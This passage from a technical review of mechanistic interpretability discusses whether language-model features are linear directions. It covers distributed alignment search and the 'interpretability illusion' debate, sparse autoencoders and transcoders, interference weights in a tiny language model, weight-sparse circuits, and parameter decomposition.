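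Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for this direction in two places between these groups of heads: the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and the neurons inside layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Each patch used a source sentence with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much the patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one, and how often the model's prediction changed to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

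| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

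The results are consistent for the residual stream but not for the MLP. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while replacing every neuron slightly increased the right name's lead. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of the effect. This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space cannot affect its output.

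Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that this may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such directions real facts about a network's geometry, because activations normally vary in ways that later weights ignore. A genuine direction will therefore often have a disconnected part too.

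To show that the test can reject a genuine direction, Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the three-unit network. Removing the disconnected part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives only 1.8. However, Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to lower the result further, but it brings the result back to 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because its remaining part lies on the same line. With only one output, the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two directions, so this network is a poor example for either side.

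Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the misleading direction and the genuine one is artificial in the three-unit network, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch changed at most 4.2% of predictions, whereas they had seen interchange accuracies of around 85% in a study of another language model. They infer from the low figure that the search found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a patch that nearly halves the lead matters even if it seldom changes the prediction by itself.

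The best support for Makelov and colleagues is that the MLP does not pass on the new name order when all its neurons are given their real activations from the other sentence. The MLP could still contain two subspaces that both carry the order and cancel each other out. But Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions in most MLPs between components that communicate, and it would be strange if all of these MLPs contained such a pair. The patch is therefore evidence that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it. Only evidence of normal use would support the linear representation hypothesis's claim about use.

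### Controls that make a result informative

An untrained network is a useful control because it cannot have learned the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tried their linear search on untrained versions of the network for pairs of objects. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layers were small but rose when they were far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains more accidental structure. The control network should therefore be the same size as the trained one. This control would also have revealed the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, since Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

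Testing on new inputs catches maps that memorise their training data, provided the inputs are different enough. In the Pythia experiments, the names had to be new as well as the sentences. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that distributed alignment search can overfit when its training data contain few names. But testing on new inputs does not rule out a dormant pathway, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 small still had its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

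Comparing a direction with the model's weights is a stricter test, because the weights do not depend on the search. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream would most shift the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the direction they had learned was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the S-Inhibition heads write to the learned direction. Because one set of heads writes the signal along this direction and another uses it, this is a convincing case of a linear feature in a circuit. Small transformers are well suited to this kind of check. In modular addition, for example, Nanda and colleagues used the weight matrices to find the ten directions they removed.

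A patch inside an MLP can add a second route alongside the one the network actually uses, but a patch in the residual stream cannot, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through the stream. The patches in the Othello and Sudoku networks were in the stream, so this problem is less of a worry for them.

To test whether a code is linear, researchers also need to compare linear and nonlinear maps of similar capacity. They could choose maps that do equally badly on an untrained network, then see which does better on the trained one. Sutter and colleagues did not match their maps this way. They found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, while their most complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. This inclined them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they could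 not give a formal reason. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task themselves.

Nonlinear maps are more informative when researchers specify their form in advance. For example, Csordás and colleagues edited onion codes using scaled token vectors, a form with little flexibility to imitate an arbitrary algorithm.

A similar test is possible for the Pizza algorithm in modular addition. Rotating the vector sum that enters the MLP by the right amount at each frequency should change the answer to any chosen number. But adding the same number to both inputs would rotate the sum in the same way, so a successful test would not show whether the sum already represents the answer.

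## Feature dictionaries and weights in tiny language models

If features are directions, the connection between two of them can be described by a single number, the dot product of the vector that one component adds to the residual stream and the weight vector that a later component uses to detect its own feature. In principle, one could write down all these numbers and read the circuit from them. This nearly worked for modular addition, where ten directions carried the whole answer. But even a tiny language model has thousands of features, and nobody has a list of them in advance.

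### Learning the features from activations

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find the circles for days and months, learn such a list. They turn an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$ and then try to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. In a common version, training minimises

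$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises active features, so training favours explanations that use few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It therefore imitates the MLP's computation as well as describing an activation. Researchers can replace the MLP's neurons with the transcoder's features and study the weights into and out of those features.

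Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the method widely known with *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2023. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP of a one-layer language model and found many interpretable features, including one for Hebrew text and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a one-layer model the MLP's output goes straight to the unembedding, so each feature has a fixed weight to the logit of each token, apart from the rescaling by normalisation.

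### What a good dictionary leaves open

A successful dictionary is weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because the method assumes it. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so it describes any code as a sum of them. For example, the four possible sequences in the onion code with two tokens lie on an arc after normalisation. A dictionary can give each sequence its own direction and a threshold of 0.93, and rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature. All four features would have a clear meaning, but the network stores two items by magnitude and removes them one at a time. The circles for days and months are a milder case of the same problem, since a dictionary covers them with many similar directions.

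The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) enlarged transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, and the number in use grew almost in proportion. They found that the larger transcoders mostly split broad features into narrower ones instead of finding new ones. So a direction in a dictionary is not necessarily a unit of the network.

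A dictionary also does not account for everything in the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When its output replaced that layer's activations, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. Such an error is hard to interpret because the missing part may consist of rarer directions that a larger dictionary would find, or of features that are not directions, or the autoencoder may have been trained poorly.

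A transcoder can even match an MLP's output exactly while computing it differently. Suppose an MLP receives two yes-or-no values $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. One neuron copies $a$ to a direction $u$, and another copies $b$ to a perpendicular direction $v$, both of length 1. The obvious transcoder has the same two features. Here is another that gives the same output for all four inputs:

| Feature | Writes |
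|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $u$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $v$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $u+v$ |

When both values are 1, the obvious transcoder has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, while this one has a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, because $u+v$ has length 1.41. The penalties are equal for the other inputs, so training favors the wrong mechanism. Anyone who read its weights would conclude that $a$ suppresses the feature for $b$, which never happens in the MLP. Setting both values to 0.5 would reveal the difference, because the MLP would output half of each direction and the transcoder would output nothing. Both transcoders write along fixed directions, so the wrong one misrepresents the circuit but not the linearity of the output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note Anthropic published in July 2025, discusses transcoders that learn the wrong mechanism.

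GPT-2 small shows signs of such a mismatch. In its greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder trained on the same model, with 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%. Each feature can write to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. The most influential features on this prompt did promote large numbers, but some barely depended on the starting year, and one promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Goodfire notes that this measures each feature in isolation, so several features together may still make the right comparison, though the transcoder would then still split the computation differently from the neurons.

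### Connections that nobody intended

Suppose a dictionary did find exactly the right features. The connections between them could still be misleading, because directions that overlap produce connections that serve no purpose. Take the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, in which five features share two dimensions. The model's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. The actual weights are the dot products of the directions:

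| Connection | Number | Ideal weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature to itself | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| To either neighbour | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| To either of the other two | 10 | 0 | −0.81 |

Twenty of the 25 weights arise because the model has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Someone who read these weights as a circuit would find strong inhibition between unrelated features, even though the features are encoded linearly by construction. Weights that are hard to interpret are therefore no evidence against linear features, because we expect both under superposition.

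*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these by-products interference weights. One way to recognise them is to train the same network twice from different random starting points. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a similar pattern when comparing the weights from features to logits in two language models, which suggested that real models have interference weights too. For the base64 feature, the weights that made sense overlapped in size with those that did not, so ignoring the small ones would not have separated them.

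Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones, which nobody knows for a real model. The second needs only the trained model, and counts a weight as interference if removing that single weight does not raise the loss.

### 331 million weights, one at a time

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. This is the one-layer network of 2.9 million parameters whose paths multiply out to about 331 million weights. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream and four attention heads, and it learned from English text and computer code. The dictionary that replaces its MLP is a transcoder with 4,096 features. The weights belong to six kinds of path:

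| Path | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score | 104.9 |

These weights reproduce the original network exactly if the transcoder's error is added back at each token. The error remains unexplained, and the measurements below do not cover it.

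The first example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, written in capitals. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output ranks it first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

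A faulty dictionary is an unlikely explanation for this weight, because tokens and logits have known vectors and the direct path between them involves no transcoder. Even with exact knowledge of all these directions, that path would still have a large, meaningless weight.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. For a weight $w$ that leads to a logit, let $s$ be the activity of its source and $p$ the probability the model gives to the target token. Then

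$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12 w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1-p(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\cdot c\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 2 and the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.001, while the weight to "E" is 1 and "E" has a probability of 0.3. Averaged over the places where "IN" occurs, the effectiveness of the first weight is 0.002 and that of the second is 0.105. If "E" is correct 30% of the time, removing its weight raises the loss by 0.09. Removing the weight to "utions" lowers the loss by 0.0009. Other paths already make "utions" so improbable that its large weight hardly matters. In the real model, its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, the top targets were all plausible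 upper-case endings, with "T" first and "E" second.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful. Those from a feature for Chinese text, for example, went to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for the endings of French and other European words went to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved those weights down, though some harmful weights stayed near the top.

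A third feature was active at line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, but these were almost irrelevant because the position signal that arrives through attention nearly cancels the one that arrives directly. The important inputs were negative weights from spaces and other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies the signal that the text is a block of code, and the negative weights keep the feature inactive unless the current token is a line break. Even in this network, someone who looked only at the largest weights would have missed how the feature works.

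### Too many useful weights

Most of the 331 million weights have very little effect on the loss. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, 70% by 0.01 and 85% by 0.07. The whole network improves on uniform guessing by 4.94 nats, so removing 85% of the weights eliminates about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more.

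The weights that survive are still too many to read. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness over a billion tokens for a random sample of 7,765 weights. The mean was positive for 47.6% of them, and tens of percent of the sample were helpful by a margin too large to be chance. In total, the helpful weights helped about 13 times as much as the harmful ones hurt. About 8 million weights, or 2.4% of the full set, would provide 90% of the total help, but that is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. Providing 99% would take 13.6% of the full set. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

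Since helpfulness measures the effect on the loss directly, Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the network much sparser. They blame the basis, which is the set of units that the weights connect. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and each makes 1,000 word-beginning tokens more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes 500,000 helpful weights, but adding a unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 1,500. Tokens might also be grouped by language or part of speech. Some of the transcoder's features, and probably the attention heads, still mix unrelated functions.

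This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has found the better basis. A one-layer language model learns, among other things, which tokens tend to follow which, and some of those facts may not reduce to anything shorter. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether the features are linear. It shows that knowing the directions is not enough to make the weights readable, even for tokens and logits, whose directions are known exactly.

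### Training with few weights from the start

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. A node in such a circuit is a single neuron, attention channel or connection to a coordinate of the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The researchers deleted nodes by fixing them at their average activation. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

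One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to check by hand. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and a second writes a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single quote. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The kind of quote is thus encoded by the sign of a one-dimensional feature.

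Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one coordinate, and a later head applies a threshold to it. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. These are good tests because the researchers predicted mistakes that they would not otherwise have looked for.

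Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits by deletion. Deleting everything except the circuit preserved performance on the task, while deleting only the circuit severely damaged it. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

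Like dictionaries, these circuits are limited as evidence for linear features. If a neuron can connect to only a few coordinates of the stream, training strongly favors putting each feature on a single coordinate. Training an ordinary transformer doesn't create this pressure. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for quote type and used a linear map to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double one. A similar change for a different task worked less well. The quote result suggests that the ordinary model has a usable direction for quote type, but Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

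### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases, and the circuits looked sensible, but Drori found several reasons to doubt that the complete model was using them.

The search could find circuits for behaviour the model does not have. One task was to continue "when Rita went to the shop," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. Drori changed the answers to the nonsensical "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

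Some circuits also worked differently from the complete model. One head attended strongly to the name in the complete model but equally to all tokens in the circuit for the same task. The head still passed on the right information, but only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive except at names. A node in another circuit was active for female names, whereas in the complete model it was active for male ones.

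The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun that matches the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. One of the complete models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search on this model 100 times, and 77 runs found circuits that reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender.

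Normalisation is part of the problem. Removing most of the nodes shortens the final vector, and normalisation then magnifies the rest, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation is only part of the explanation.

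Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also differed from the original by setting deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average. Drori suspects in hindsight that using the averages might have been more faithful. The findings therefore do not refute the circuits for quotes and brackets, which Gao and colleagues had also checked by patching individual nodes. But the findings show that a small, sensible-looking circuit with a low loss is not necessarily faithful to the model.

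### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It divides each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the pieces should be as simple as possible, and that the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input.

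The method makes weaker assumptions about features than a dictionary does. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, whatever the activations look like, so finding the pieces does not show that features are one-dimensional. For example, a matrix that passes on a circular feature would need two pieces.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested the method on a known circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a task that requires an induction head. The decomposition recovered both steps of the circuit. The query and key matrices used only one piece each, as did the first head's value matrix. The second head's value matrix used 11, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which doesn't fit on a single direction. The decomposed model reproduced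 the original model's outputs almost exactly, but it reproduced the first head's attention pattern less accurately.

Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 mattered for any one token. In separate runs, the number in use stayed nearly the same when they allowed up to eight times as many pieces, so this method does not seem to split its units the way a transcoder does. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair of pieces made a whole layer attend to recent tokens, a behaviour that researchers usually attribute to a single head.

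Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which pieces count as unimportant only if the output stays the same when any combination of them is removed, in whole or in part. Training includes an adversarial search for the combinations that change the output most. A search like the one Drori criticised could discard two pieces that each have a large effect. If one raises a logit by 3 and the other lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged.

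The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows what difference the adversary makes. The model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Without the adversary, a circuit of six pieces predicted it with a probability of 0.895. This circuit is easy to read. One route carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and another detects the verb and predicts a pronoun. But a faithful circuit should not give a so much higher probability than the model it describes. With the adversary, the circuit had 150 pieces. Most of the six were among its strongest, so the short account describes the main routes but leaves out most of the computation. The adversary could still lower the larger circuit's probability to 0.443.

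The pieces can also be edited to change the model's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues picked one that responds to a colon or similar character when it begins an emoticon, but hardly at all elsewhere. They kept its input direction and replaced its output direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is direct evidence for one linear feature in the middle of a language model, since a single dot product detects it and the edit changes the output as predicted. They admit that they chose an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

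The decomposition as a whole is less reliable than this example. With only the important pieces active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to about 3, a level the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. An adversary that searched longer than it had during training could still change the output completely by removing supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect resistance is desirable, because an adversary can also break a correct decomposition by adding up many tiny interference effects. They do not know how much resistance is enough. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the method can overlook backup mechanisms. If two parts of a network do the same job, a decomposition that uses as few pieces as possible may include only one of them, as happened in a toy model built to test this.

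Interference could be a problem here too, because the 10,000 pieces in the language model share a stream of 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Turner and colleagues expect that multiplying out the connections between such pieces would produce the same kind of interference weights they found between tokens and logits. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate the useful part of a weight from a known amount of interference.
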